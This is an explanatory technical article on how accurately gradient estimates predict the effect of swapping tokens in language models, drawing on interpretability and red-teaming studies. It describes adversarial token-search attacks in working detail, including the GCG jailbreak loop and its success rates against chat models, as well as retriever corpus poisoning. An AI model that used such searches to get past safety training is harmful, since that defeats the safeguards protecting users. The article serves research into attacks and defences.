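# How reliable gradient estimates of token changes are in interpretability and red-teaming

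## Estimating the effect of a token change from a gradient

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. People who study these models often want to know how the output depends on one small piece of the input. In interpretability research, which tries to explain why a trained model produces the outputs it does, they look for the words that affected the output. In red-teaming, where testers attack a model to expose its weaknesses, they look for a word that would make the model misbehave. The direct method is to edit the text, run the model again and compare the outputs, but this is impractical for millions of edits. Many tools instead use a gradient, which they calculate once on the original text and use to predict the effect of every possible edit. This takes much less computation, but some of the predictions are badly wrong.

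### Tokens, embeddings and gradients

Before a model can process text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the transformer the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer starts by looking up a vector of numbers for each token, called the token embedding. In an example from *A Mathematical Explanation of Transformers* (2025), each word of "Life is like a boat" is one token and each token gets 512 numbers, so the sentence becomes a table of 5 rows and 512 columns. Everything the model does afterwards is arithmetic on that table. Real vocabularies are large. The embedding table of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, is roughly 248,320 tokens by 1,024 numbers, according to the online lesson *Chapter 3 · Embeddings*.

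One can also write the lookup as a multiplication. A one-hot vector is as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 at the chosen token and 0 everywhere else, and multiplying it by the embedding table gives that token's row. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025), a tutorial on the calculus behind transformers, describes the embedding layer this way. This turns the choice of token into a list of numbers, so one can take derivatives with respect to it. The tutorial mentions adversarial attacks and attribution as cases where those derivatives are worth keeping.

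The function being differentiated is usually a loss, a single number that measures how far the model's output is from some target. For language models, the loss is commonly the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the target text. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69. Running the model on an input to get the loss is called a forward pass.

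The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each input number, and each slope measures how fast the loss rises as that number increases while the others stay fixed. A backward pass computes all the slopes at once by applying the chain rule of calculus from the loss back through the layers. Developers normally run it during training to find out how to adjust the model's parameters. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) explain in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* how to use the same steps to compute slopes with respect to the input, leaving the parameters unchanged.

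### The formula

Suppose the text has token *a* at some position and someone proposes to put token *b* there. Write $e_a$ and $e_b$ for the two embeddings and $g$ for the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the embedding at that position, taken while *a* is still in place. For a small step away from $e_a$, the loss changes by about the sum, over all coordinates, of slope times distance moved. That sum is the dot product of the gradient and the step. Swapping *a* for *b* is a step of $e_b - e_a$, so

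$$L(b) - L(a) \approx g^\top (e_b - e_a).$$

The left side is the exact effect, which takes a new forward pass to measure. The right side is the first-order estimate, which keeps only the linear term of a Taylor expansion. The derivation doesn't guarantee a small step, because embeddings of different tokens are separate points and training determines the distance between them.

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) used the formula in this form to search for short strings that push a model towards a chosen output whatever text follows. One such string, "zoning tapping fiennes", cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%.

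Taking the gradient with respect to the one-hot vector gives the same scores in a more convenient layout. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to entry *b* is $G_b = g^\top e_b$. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding table once therefore gives $G_b$ for every token in the vocabulary, and the first-order estimate for replacing token *a* with token *b* is $G_b - G_a$ (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Faster-GCG*). At a given position, $G_a$ is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect their ranking and many implementations omit it.

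Leaving out $G_a$ is harmless only when comparing swaps at the same position, because each position has its own current token and so its own $G_a$. *Make Text Unlearnable* (Li, Liu and Gao, 2023) ranks every combination of position and substitute word in a text by $G_b$ alone, so its ranking across positions can differ from the order given by the first-order estimate.

### HotFlip and the saving in computation

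*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) made this estimate a standard tool for text. Papernot and colleagues had used a similar method a year earlier, searching for a dictionary word whose embedding differed from the current word's in the directions given by the signs of the gradient. That search ignored how steep each slope was and how far each coordinate moved. *HotFlip* uses both. It represents a swap as a vector with −1 at the old symbol and +1 at the new one, and takes the slope of the loss along that vector, which is again $G_b - G_a$.

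Their main target was a news classifier that reads text character by character. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" in a story about Soweto changed the classifier's prediction from "World" at 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" at 95%. To combine several changes, they used a beam search, which keeps the most promising partial edits at each step and recomputes the gradient after each change. Changing at most 10% of the characters, the search fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the texts, even when the wrong answer needed a confidence of 0.9. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, point out that such step-by-step searching can miss changes that matter only in combination, as in a double negative.

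The gradient estimate takes far less computation than an exact search, which needs one forward pass for every possible token at every position. For a prompt of 20 tokens and the Qwen vocabulary above, that is nearly five million forward passes to find the best single swap. The gradient method needs one forward pass, one backward pass and a multiplication by the embedding table. That multiplication is not trivial with such a large vocabulary, but Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) note in *AutoPrompt* that it takes the same number of multiplications as the model's own output layer, which scores the whole vocabulary anyway. They used the estimate to find prompts that bring out information already in a model about facts or sentiment, not to attack it.

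They used the estimates only to shortlist the *k* most promising tokens, then measured the exact effect of each with a forward pass and chose from those measurements. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack on chatbots that also uses gradient estimates to shortlist tokens and forward passes to choose among them.

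Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) warn in *White-to-Black* that the HotFlip estimate "is not guaranteed to be correct". They built a variant that uses gradients only to discard poor candidates, then runs the model on many of the rest to measure their exact effects. Against a classifier of toxic comments, the variant needed 3.2 character changes on average, while HotFlip with a beam of ten needed 4.5, but each of the variant's attacks took nearly three times as long. The gradient estimate alone therefore missed better edits, though it still found edits that worked.

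### A worked example

Two dimensions are enough to see how the estimate can go wrong. Let the loss be

$$L(x, y) = -x + 2y^2,$$

and let the vocabulary have three tokens: the current one at (0, 0), token A at (1, 0) and token B at (3, 2). Lower loss is better.

The slope in the *x* direction is −1 everywhere, and the slope in the *y* direction is 4*y*, which is 0 at the current token, so the gradient there is (−1, 0). Taking its dot product with each token's embedding gives scores of 0 for the current token, −1 for A, and (−1)(3) + (0)(2) = −3 for B. Because the current token's score is 0, these scores are also the first-order estimates.

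Evaluating the loss at the coordinates gives the exact effects. The starting value is L(0, 0) = 0. For A, L(1, 0) = −1, and for B, L(3, 2) = −3 + 2·4 = 5.

| Token | Embedding | First-order estimate | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| B | (3, 2) | −3 | +5 |

A search that followed the ranking would pick B and raise the loss by 5, whereas A would have lowered it. The estimate for A is exact because the loss is linear in *x*. The error of 8 for B comes entirely from the $2y^2$ term, which is flat at the starting point and gets steeper further out. This change in the gradient along the way is called curvature.

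The gradient itself is correct. Moving a fraction *t* of the way towards B changes the loss by $-3t + 8t^2$, which is negative as long as *t* is below 3/8. An image attack could stop within that range, since pixel values vary almost continuously. Text has no token partway to B, so the search must either switch to B or keep the current token.

Suppose the search shortlists both A and B and measures the exact effect of each. It gets −1 for A and +5 for B, so it picks A, the best available token, even though the gradient ranked B above A.

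### What "reliable" can mean

The estimate for B had the wrong size, sign and rank, but the search with a shortlist still succeeded. In real models, too, an estimate can fail in one of these ways and not in others, so a claim that gradient estimates work, or that they don't, means little unless it specifies whether they have to get the size, the sign or the rank right, or only be good enough for the search to succeed.

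The most demanding standard is that the estimate match the exact effect in size. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) reports a direct check on eight chains of reasoning about school maths problems from the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The experiment shrank one token's internal activation at one layer by a chosen fraction and compared the drop in the answer's log-probability with the first-order prediction. The median agreed to within about 10%. That is a good result on a fairly gentle test, but shrinking a vector is different from swapping a token, and the median doesn't show how widely the results varied. The comparison also included only places where full removal had a large exact effect, so it would miss places where the gradient predicted a large effect and nothing happened.

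An estimate can get the sign of a change in loss right and still be far off on its size. Li, Liu and Gao wanted word changes that *lower* the training loss, so that a model would learn nothing useful from someone's personal text. The predicted direction was generally correct in their experiments. But in one case the loss fell from 0.4457 to 0.0782 while the score predicted a fall of 0.0012, about 300 times too small. In another case the score was 11 times too small. Some of that gap may come from the missing $G_a$ term rather than the linear approximation.

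Estimates can also be judged by whether they rank all the candidates in the right order. The ranking can be right even when the sizes are wrong. If every estimate were exactly half the exact effect, for example, the ranking would be perfect. Correct ranking matters most for methods that act on the top-ranked candidate without checking it. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes one such method, meant to stop outsiders from training a copy of a model on its written reasoning. The method finds the position and token with the largest estimated harm to the copy's learning, makes that swap and repeats. In the toy example, it would pick whichever token the gradient ranked first.

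Methods that test a shortlist of replacements need much less accuracy from the gradient. The list only has to contain a few good candidates, and their order doesn't matter if the method tests every entry. A robustness study, *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), takes the 50 tokens with the largest estimated increase in loss at each chosen position and then evaluates replacements from that list directly. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the backward pass in GCG with a separately trained gradient predictor. The justification is that the method still uses the true loss to choose the final replacement, so the predicted gradient need not be exact. Shortlist methods can still miss a good token if the gradient ranks it too low to be tested.

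The loosest standard is that the estimate leads to a useful final result. To save time during adversarial training in *HotFlip*, for example, Ebrahimi and colleagues took one backward pass per training text and applied all the top-ranked character changes at once, up to 20% of the text. This estimates the combined effect only crudely, because each change alters the gradient for the others. Training on the altered texts still lowered the attack's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32%, while training on texts with random character changes lowered it only to 95.63%.

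Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026) rely on the same kind of evidence in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*. A reward model scores each step of a solution to a maths problem, and they want to know which tokens in the step deserve the credit. They define a token's influence as the change in the score when a padding token replaces it. They estimate this for all tokens with one forward and one backward pass, whereas measuring it exactly would take one forward pass per token. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks was 50.6% when every token in a step got the same step reward and 53.8% when the reward was divided according to estimated influence.

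That gain is evidence that the estimates carry some information, but it is little evidence of their accuracy, since Wu and colleagues judge them by the trained model's scores and not against the exact effects. Their best version uses only the magnitude of each estimate; a version that also used the sign reached 52.6%. They suspect that an imbalance between positive and negative shares explains the difference. Unreliable signs would also produce this pattern, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

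Nothing in the formula requires the changed vector to be a token embedding. *DataDignity* (2026) applies it to a model's internal activations, to rank documents by how much mixing in each one's vector would raise the probability of a given answer, and cautions that the ranking is accurate only while the mixing weight is small. Other tools differ in what they change and in which standard they have to meet:

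- Token search swaps input tokens to raise or lower a loss, and mostly needs good shortlists.
- Saliency scores say which input tokens mattered to an output, often through the product of gradient and embedding that *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes, and they need at least the right order.
- Attribution patching estimates what would happen if an internal activation took its value from another input, and needs order and size to be good enough to find the parts of the model that matter.
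- Steering moves a text or an activation in the direction a gradient indicates, and needs that direction to keep working over a step of useful length.
- Influence estimation predicts how a model would differ without a certain training example, where the exact check means training the model again.

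## Why a linear estimate can be wrong

### The terms that the estimate leaves out

Write $d = e_b - e_a$ for the step from the current token's embedding to the new one. If the loss is smooth, Taylor's theorem splits the exact effect of the swap into three parts:

$$L(b) - L(a) = g^\top d + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top H d + R_3.$$

The first-order estimate keeps only the $g^\top d$ term. The $H$ in the middle term is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that shows how each slope changes as each coordinate changes. Multiplying it by the step $d$ on both sides gives the curvature along that step. The remainder $R_3$ contains everything else, and for short steps it shrinks with the cube of the step's length.

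In the toy example, the loss was $-x + 2y^2$ and the step to token B was (3, 2). The only nonzero second derivative is the one with respect to *y*, which is 4, so the curvature term is ½ · 4 · 2² = +8. Adding it to the first-order estimate of −3 gives +5, the exact effect. The result is exact because the toy loss, unlike a language model's, is quadratic and has no cubic remainder.

We can also bound the error without knowing the exact curvature. If the curvature never exceeds *M* in any direction between the two points, the first-order estimate is wrong by at most ½*M* times the squared length of the step. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) uses this bound to justify treating a model's tendency towards a behaviour as a linear function of its internal activations, but only in a small enough neighbourhood. In the toy example *M* is 4, so the bound is 26 for token B and 2 for token A, while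 the actual errors were 8 and 0. A long step can produce a large error but doesn't have to, because the loss may be linear in that direction.

A linear estimate quickly becomes more accurate as the step gets shorter. At a tenth of the length, the gradient term falls to a tenth, the curvature term to a hundredth and the cubic remainder to roughly a thousandth. Image attacks can keep their steps short, which *Functional Homotopy* (Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) gives as the reason linear approximations work well for images and less well for text, where the distance between tokens can be substantial. The only way to shorten a token swap is to choose a different token, so some search methods penalise distant candidates.

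### How far apart tokens are

Few papers measure embedding distances with gradient estimates in mind. The most useful figures come from certification, where researchers try to prove that a model's behaviour stays the same for every input within some radius of a given one. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves such guarantees for attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much each position draws on the others. For BERT-tiny, a very small language model, the certified radii of 0.001 to 0.002 were only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token. The guarantees therefore did not cover even the shortest token swap, which was at least 14 times the radius.

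*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a toy classifier. It measures the distances between words and misspellings that drop a letter, and between synonyms, antonyms and random word pairs. The certified radius of 0.0001 was well below the average distance for a misspelling. Neither result shows where the first-order estimate becomes inaccurate, because a proof can fail at a radius where the model still behaves well. Both proofs also cover changes to every position at once, which is harder than covering a single swap.

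Some tokens lie close together. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, give as examples pairs that differ only by a leading space, such as "hi" and " hi", and some punctuation marks and special tokens. They argue that swapping such neighbours barely changes the output, but that only a small fraction of possible swaps are this harmless. The gradient is probably most accurate for these swaps, but they are the least useful to a red-teamer.

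### Saturation

A sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. At an input of 4, its value is 0.982 and its slope is 0.0177. Suppose that swapping a token moves the input from 4 to −4. The first-order estimate of the change in the output is 0.0177 × (−8) = −0.14, but the output falls to 0.018, a change of −0.96. The estimate has the right sign but is nearly seven times too small. This happens because the function is saturated, or nearly flat, at the starting point, so the gradient there barely reflects the steeper drop further along.

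Adding the next terms of the Taylor expansion doesn't repair the estimate as it did for token B:

| Terms included | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Gradient | −0.14 |
| Gradient and curvature | −0.69 |
| Gradient, curvature and cubic term | −2.03 |
| Exact effect | −0.96 |

Adding the curvature term improves the estimate, but the cubic term then brings the predicted fall to about 2, which is impossible because the output starts at 0.982 and can't go below 0. The Taylor series for a sigmoid at 4 converges only for steps shorter than about 5.1, and this step has length 8. A tool that measured the sigmoid's input instead of its output would have predicted a change of −8, which is exactly right.

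Attention has the same problem. For each position, an attention head (one of several attention units in a layer) computes a score for every position it can draw on, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. With two positions whose scores differ by 4, the weights are 0.982 and 0.018, and their slopes are the same as in the sigmoid example. A new token that reversed the scores would move nearly all the attention to the other position, but the gradient would predict a shift of 0.14. The gradient can still capture how the swap changes the information the head copies from the favoured position, but it mostly misses the change in the attention weights.

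A tiny gradient can have causes other than saturated attention. Zhang and colleagues trained a 1,218-parameter transformer with two attention heads to find a marked token. The gradient linked to one head was about 50,000 times smaller than the other's, so pruning by gradient would remove that head, even though its attention followed the marked token. Removing either head left ordinary accuracy at 100%, but under small adversarial changes to the embeddings, accuracy fell to 90% without the low-gradient head and stayed at 100% without the other. Saturation is unlikely to explain the tiny gradient, because the low-gradient head spread its attention almost evenly over the six positions. In eight of 20 training runs, pruning by gradient and pruning by the certification method would keep different heads, and the gradient's choice was worse in all eight at the larger of two perturbation sizes. Zhang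 and colleagues leave open whether this happens in large models.

Sometimes the flatness comes from the quantity being measured. Researchers often compare a model's predictions before and after an edit using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. The unedited text is therefore always at the minimum, where the gradient is zero. As Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Jacobian Scopes*, this makes the first-order estimate exactly zero for every token, however important. The leading term is quadratic, and they show how to compute it from first derivatives alone.

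### How far a model stays near-linear

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took pairs of prompts that differed only in the last token. They recorded each prompt's activation at that token after the model's first layer, then moved from one activation to the other in 50 small steps. At each step they ran the remaining layers and measured how far the final activation had moved.

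In Qwen2-0.5B, the result depended on how similar the prompts were. Between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate, so a linear estimate should do well. Between "the street was very" and "the street was in", the output hardly moved at first, then jumped, then hardly moved again, much like the sigmoid. The experiment did not include gradient estimates, but a flat start means the slope at the real token is small, so a first-order estimate of the whole change would be far too low.

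Among models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the jumps were sharper in larger models. They also became sharper during training, while models with random weights were close to linear. If the trend with size continues, gradient estimates will be less reliable in today's largest models, but results up to 7 billion parameters are weak evidence for that. In the bigger Qwen2 models, similar and dissimilar pairs also looked more alike, so even a swap between near-synonyms may not be close to linear.

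Janiak and colleagues saw the same pattern in several other model families but not in Gemma. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) did find it in Gemma-2-9B and in five other models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They gradually turned an early activation towards a chosen direction and found that small turns had little effect near the end of the network. The two papers perturbed activations differently, which may explain why they disagree about Gemma. Both studied internal activations, so the distance over which a model stays nearly linear around an actual token embedding remains largely unmeasured.

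### Cancellation and normalisation

A token can affect the output by several routes at once, some raising the loss and some lowering it. When large effects nearly cancel, small errors in each can exceed the remaining total. For example, if the gradient predicts +10 through one route and −9 through another, while the exact contributions are +9 and −11, both predictions are within 20% of the exact values. But the estimated total is +1 and the exact total is −2, so the sign is wrong. The same can happen in an average over many texts if a token helps in some and hurts in others. When those effects nearly cancel, even exact estimates average to almost nothing and hide a token that matters in every text.

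Normalisation layers add another kind of error. They repeatedly rescale a transformer's activations to a standard size, dividing each vector by a measure of its magnitude. A simplified layer might scale every vector to length 1. If the input is (1, 0) and an edit adds 3 to the second coordinate, the gradient predicts an output of (1, 3), but the layer produces (0.32, 0.95) because it divides the larger vector by a larger number. Saturation made the estimate too small, but here it is about three times too large for the second coordinate, and it misses the fall in the first. This happens because a linear estimate grows in proportion to the step, while a normalisation layer's output has a limit. In their proofs, Zhang and colleagues use the fact that no coordinate of a normalised 768-number vector can exceed about 27.7 before the layer's learned scaling and shift.

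### Points that correspond to no token

The gradient describes the loss only very close to the current embedding, where there is normally no other token. *The structure of the token space for large language models* (2024) makes the general point that only part of the embedding space corresponds to anything in the language. The gradient therefore depends on the loss at points that no text can reach, although the exact effect of a swap depends only on the loss at the two tokens.

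In principle, two models could have the same loss on every possible text but entirely different gradients, so a gradient estimate may bear no relation to the exact effect of changing a token. For example, if the tokens of an imaginary vocabulary sat at the whole numbers on a line, we could add $\sin(2\pi x)$ to the loss. The added wave is zero at every whole number, so the loss on every text and the exact effect of every token change stay the same. But the slope at every token rises by about 6.28, which can reverse the sign of the estimates.

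Real models seem better behaved than this, at least in the examples people have tried. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) reports that models treated every point between "apples" and "bananas" as a valid fruit. But the loss can still change at an uneven rate between two tokens, even if the prediction at each point is sensible. Further from real tokens, the gradients can become misleading. When Liu and colleagues shrank all of a sentence's embeddings to about 1% of their size, the gradient was concentrated on the earliest positions, regardless of which words mattered to the prediction. Some saliency scores average gradients along a path that includes such points.

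### Changing several tokens at once

If two tokens change together, by steps $d_1$ and $d_2$, the curvature part of the Taylor expansion gains a term that neither swap has alone:

$$d_1^\top H_{12}\, d_2,$$

where $H_{12}$ gives the change in the slope at one position when the other token changes. The double negative, mentioned earlier, is a simple case. Let a sentiment score be $xy$, where *x* is +1 for a positive adjective and −1 for a negative one, and *y* is −1 if the sentence contains "not" and +1 otherwise. For "the film is good", the score is 1. Changing "good" to "bad" lowers it by 2, and so does adding "not". The gradient predicts both changes exactly. For "the film is not bad", it predicts a fall of 4, but the score is still 1. The missing term is (−2)(−2) = +4.

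Measuring each swap exactly wouldn't have helped, because the error comes from adding the two effects together. The number of token pairs also grows quickly with the number of changes. Changing 20 tokens at once involves 190 pairs, before counting effects that need three or more tokens. Recomputing the gradient after each change, as the *HotFlip* beam search does, avoids these errors but requires a new backward pass each time.

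Two changes to the same activation can also interact. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim pushed activations along one meaningful direction, such as wealth or gender, and along mixtures of two. They had to push further along an even mixture than along a single direction to produce the same effect, so the overall size of the push isn't all that matters. For wealth and gender in Gemma-2-9B, their fitted curve implies a push about 6% further if the model is equally sensitive to both. Random directions showed essentially no such difference. The interaction is small compared with the double-negative example, but it shows that separate measurements don't always predict a combined effect.

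### A linear map that is exact for one input

In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) built, for a given text, a set of matrices that turn the input embeddings into the model's output embedding, the final vector from which it predicts the next token. The relative error was about one part in a million at standard numerical precision, and the method worked on models with up to 70 billion parameters. This does not show that a linear estimate of a token change would be exact, because the matrices are built for one text and changing a token produces a different text.

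The method runs the model on a text, records the attention weights, the normalisation divisors and the nonlinear factors in the other layers, and then treats them as constants, so the remaining computation is linear. A different text would produce different constants, so the linear map has to be computed again for every input. Golden states that the map does not reproduce the model's output even for inputs very close to the original text. The paper's original title could be read as claiming the opposite, and a later version has the more accurate title *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*.

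A linear map can reproduce a model's output on one text exactly and still be a poor guide to what would happen if a token changed. For example, freezing one of the two factors of $x^2$ at $x = 3$ gives the linear map $3x$, which reproduces the output of 9. If $x$ increases to 4, the true output rises by 7 to 16, but the frozen map predicts a rise of only 3. The ordinary gradient at 3 is 6, so it predicts a rise of 6, which is much closer. However, multiplying that gradient by the input gives 18, not the original output of 9. Golden likewise found that in real models, multiplying the ordinary gradient matrix by the input did not give back the output.

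## How well gradients rank replacement tokens

Gradient estimates can be wrong because of curvature, saturation and interactions between tokens. Researchers have used two methods to measure how much these errors matter in the search for a replacement token. Some rank the possible replacements by gradient and compare that order with the order from exact tests. Others run a search with and without the gradient and compare the results. The rankings are poor, in one experiment barely better than random, but the gradient often helps the search.

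### The Greedy Coordinate Gradient loop

Many of these measurements concern GCG, the search that *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* introduced. GCG looks for a short string, typically 20 tokens long, that lowers a chosen loss when added to a prompt. It changes one token per step, and each step works like this:

1. At each of the 20 positions, the search ranks the whole vocabulary by gradient and shortlists the 256 tokens with the lowest estimated loss. This gives 5,120 possible swaps.
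2. It draws 512 of these swaps at random.
3. It makes each of the 512 swaps separately and runs the model to measure the exact loss.
4. It keeps the swap with the lowest loss and starts again from the new string.

The original experiments ran for 500 steps, which comes to about 256,000 exact measurements per string.

GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist swaps. It then draws from the shortlist at random, so the token ranked 256th is as likely to be tested as the token ranked first. With these settings, each swap on the shortlist has about a one in ten chance of being tested at each step. Overrating a token therefore wastes at most one forward pass. Underrating a good token does more harm because it can keep the token off the shortlist, which for each position holds only 0.8% of a 32,000-token vocabulary.

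The loss can still rise from one step to the next when swaps are tested exactly, because the published algorithm moves to the best of the 512 swaps even if that swap is worse than the current string.

A search's success also depends on how it distributes its tests across positions. Like GCG, AutoPrompt tests a gradient shortlist, but it commits to one position before each round of tests. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* compares the two methods at making a model output an exact string, with 512 tests per step. On Vicuna-7B, AutoPrompt succeeded for 25% of the strings and GCG for 88%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the figures were 3% and 57%. Both methods use the same kind of gradient estimate, so a search's success rate doesn't measure the quality of those estimates alone.

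### How often the top-ranked token is the best

Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, compared gradient ranks with true ranks for attacks on dense retrievers. These models turn each query and each passage into a vector and return the passages whose vectors have the largest dot product with the query's. The attacker edits one passage so that the retriever returns it for as many queries as possible. The loss is the negative of the passage's average dot product with the queries, and a token's true rank depends on how much swapping it in lowers that loss.

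The gradient's top-ranked token was the best replacement 9% of the time. The gradient also "guesses within the top ten tokens 58% of the time". This could mean that its first choice was among the ten best tokens, which matters for methods that use the first choice without testing it. Or it could mean that the best token was among the gradient's top ten, which matters for methods that use a shortlist.

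Su and colleagues don't report the retriever, the number of comparisons or the number of tokens in each ranking. If they ranked a whole vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, a random order would find the best token 0.003% of the time and reach the top ten 0.03%. If they ranked only the 150 candidates that their search normally tests at each step, these rates would be 0.7% and 7%. The gradient comfortably beats chance in both cases, but we can't tell by how much without these details.

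At this rate, a method that makes the top-ranked swap without checking it, as the trace-rewriting defence does, would miss the best token about nine times in ten, although the token it picked might be nearly as good. If the best token is usually in the gradient's top ten, a shortlist of the top 256 will usually include it.

### Ranking a whole vocabulary

Wang and colleagues, who argued that linear approximations suit images better than text, tested how well gradients rank every token in the vocabulary. They took 20 harmful requests from a standard test set, each followed by a string for the search to change, and picked four random positions in each string. At each position they tried every token and recorded the exact loss. This produced 80 complete rankings per model and took about 2.6 million forward passes for each of the three models with 32,000-token vocabularies, and about 10 million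 for Llama-3, which has 128,256 tokens. They compared each exact ranking with the gradient's ranking and with a random one.

Their measure was rank-biased overlap. Let $A_d$ be the fraction of tokens that two lists share among their first $d$ entries. The overlap score is a weighted average of this fraction over all depths:

$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d \ge 1} p^{\,d-1} A_d.$$

The parameter $p$, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the weights fall with depth. Identical lists score 1. The results were as follows:

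| Model | Gradient order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0.517 | 0.50 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.506 | 0.50 |
| Mistral-v0.3 | 0.503 | 0.498 |
| Vicuna-v1.5 | 0.507 | 0.50 |

For image models, Wang and colleagues report that the overlap between gradient and exact rankings typically exceeds 0.90. For tokens, they conclude that gradients are only slightly better than random guesses. This fairly describes how gradients order the whole vocabulary, but it doesn't imply that the shortlist of top-ranked tokens is almost random.

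The reason is how the measure weights each depth. Two random orderings of $n$ tokens share, on average, a fraction $d/n$ of their first $d$ entries. With $p = 0.9$, the weights have an average depth of 10, so random orderings of 32,000 tokens would score about 10/32,000, or 0.0003. If every depth counted equally, they would score the average of $d/n$ over the whole list, which is one half. Wang and colleagues don't state $p$ and describe the measure as emphasising the top of the list, but their random rankings scored 0.50, which fits only if all depths counted almost equally. In that case, the first 256 depths make up 0.8% of the weight.

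The table below gives such a score for some hypothetical gradients. We assume 32,000 tokens, equal weights at every depth, and a random order for every token not mentioned.

| What the gradient gets right | Overlap score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.500 |
| The ten best tokens, in the right order | 0.502 |
| 51 of the 256 best tokens are on its shortlist of 256 | 0.506 |
| The 256 best tokens, in the right order | 0.535 |

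A gradient that identified the ten best tokens perfectly would score lower than the real gradient did on any of the four models, and even a perfect shortlist would score only 0.535. The third row matches Llama-2's score of 0.506. Chance would put only two of the best 256 tokens on the shortlist, so this score is compatible with a shortlist 25 times better than random. It is equally compatible with a faint correlation across the whole vocabulary and a shortlist hardly better than random. GCG would work very differently in these two cases, and the overlap score doesn't distinguish them. Wang and colleagues measured the exact loss for every token, so their data could be used to distinguish the two cases by counting how many of the best tokens appear on the gradient's shortlist.

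The low scores are a reason to doubt any method that needs a decent estimate for an arbitrary replacement token, rather than a few good tokens from the top of the ranking.

### Which swaps turn out to help

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, directly examined the replacement tokens that gradients ranked highest. They searched for prompts that activate individual directions in Gemma 2 2B's internal activations as strongly as possible, to find out what each direction responds to. The directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split a model's activations into many separate features.

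For 50 directions, they generated 128 new token swaps for each prompt recorded during earlier GCG runs. Half came from the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest, and half from tokens to which Gemma assigned high probability at that position. They then measured which swaps strengthened the activation.

Among the gradient's candidates, successful swaps were spread almost evenly over the 1,024 ranks, but the largest gains clustered at the top ranks. This suggests that GCG wastes some information by sampling uniformly from its shortlist, at least on this task.

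The gradient may still be useful despite the even spread within the top 1,024, because Gemma's vocabulary has roughly 256,000 tokens and all these candidates were already in the top 0.4%. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens from the whole vocabulary instead, successful swaps were more common among tokens the gradient ranked higher. The gradient can apparently separate promising parts of the vocabulary from the rest, but it is much worse at predicting which of its top-ranked tokens will work.

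Many of the successful swaps that Gemma itself suggested had good gradient ranks, but a second cluster, mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, was at the very bottom of the ranking. GCG would never have tested them. Cardoso and colleagues conclude that the gradient systematically undervalues some tokens. Their counts show that a gradient shortlist leaves out some useful tokens, but not how likely a low-ranked token is to help, since Gemma may simply suggest a lot of punctuation.

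The gradient may also become less useful when more of the network lies between the token and the quantity being measured. GCG reached higher activations than a gradient-free search on the early layers of Gemma, but slightly lower ones on the last layers. Curvature added by each layer could explain this, but the two searches also differ in other ways. The gradient-free search builds its prompts from tokens to which the model assigns high probability, which may work better for later layers.

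### Gradient-chosen and random substitutions

Another way to judge the gradient is to measure what it adds to the final result. *How Perturbations Propagate* does this without a long search. The experiment took 300 passages from Wikipedia and replaced up to 30% of the tokens in each, trying to make the text as hard as possible for a model to predict. At each position it tested its gradient shortlist of 50 tokens and kept the best, provided the loss really rose. For comparison, it put random tokens at the same positions. The average losses were:

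| Model | Gradient shortlist, tested | Random token, untested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11.03 | 8.52 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 9.87 | 8.41 |
| GPT-2 Large | 10.68 | 8.35 |
| GPT-2 XL | 10.34 | 8.29 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 10.09 | 8.87 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.80 | 8.61 |

The gradient-guided swaps did more damage on all six models. They also did more damage when the experiment changed at most 5% of the tokens, by a margin of 0.53 to 0.65.

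This isn't a fair measure of the gradient, because the guided method got 50 exact tests per position and the random method got none. Choosing the best of 50 random tokens would also have beaten a single random token, but the experiment didn't test this.

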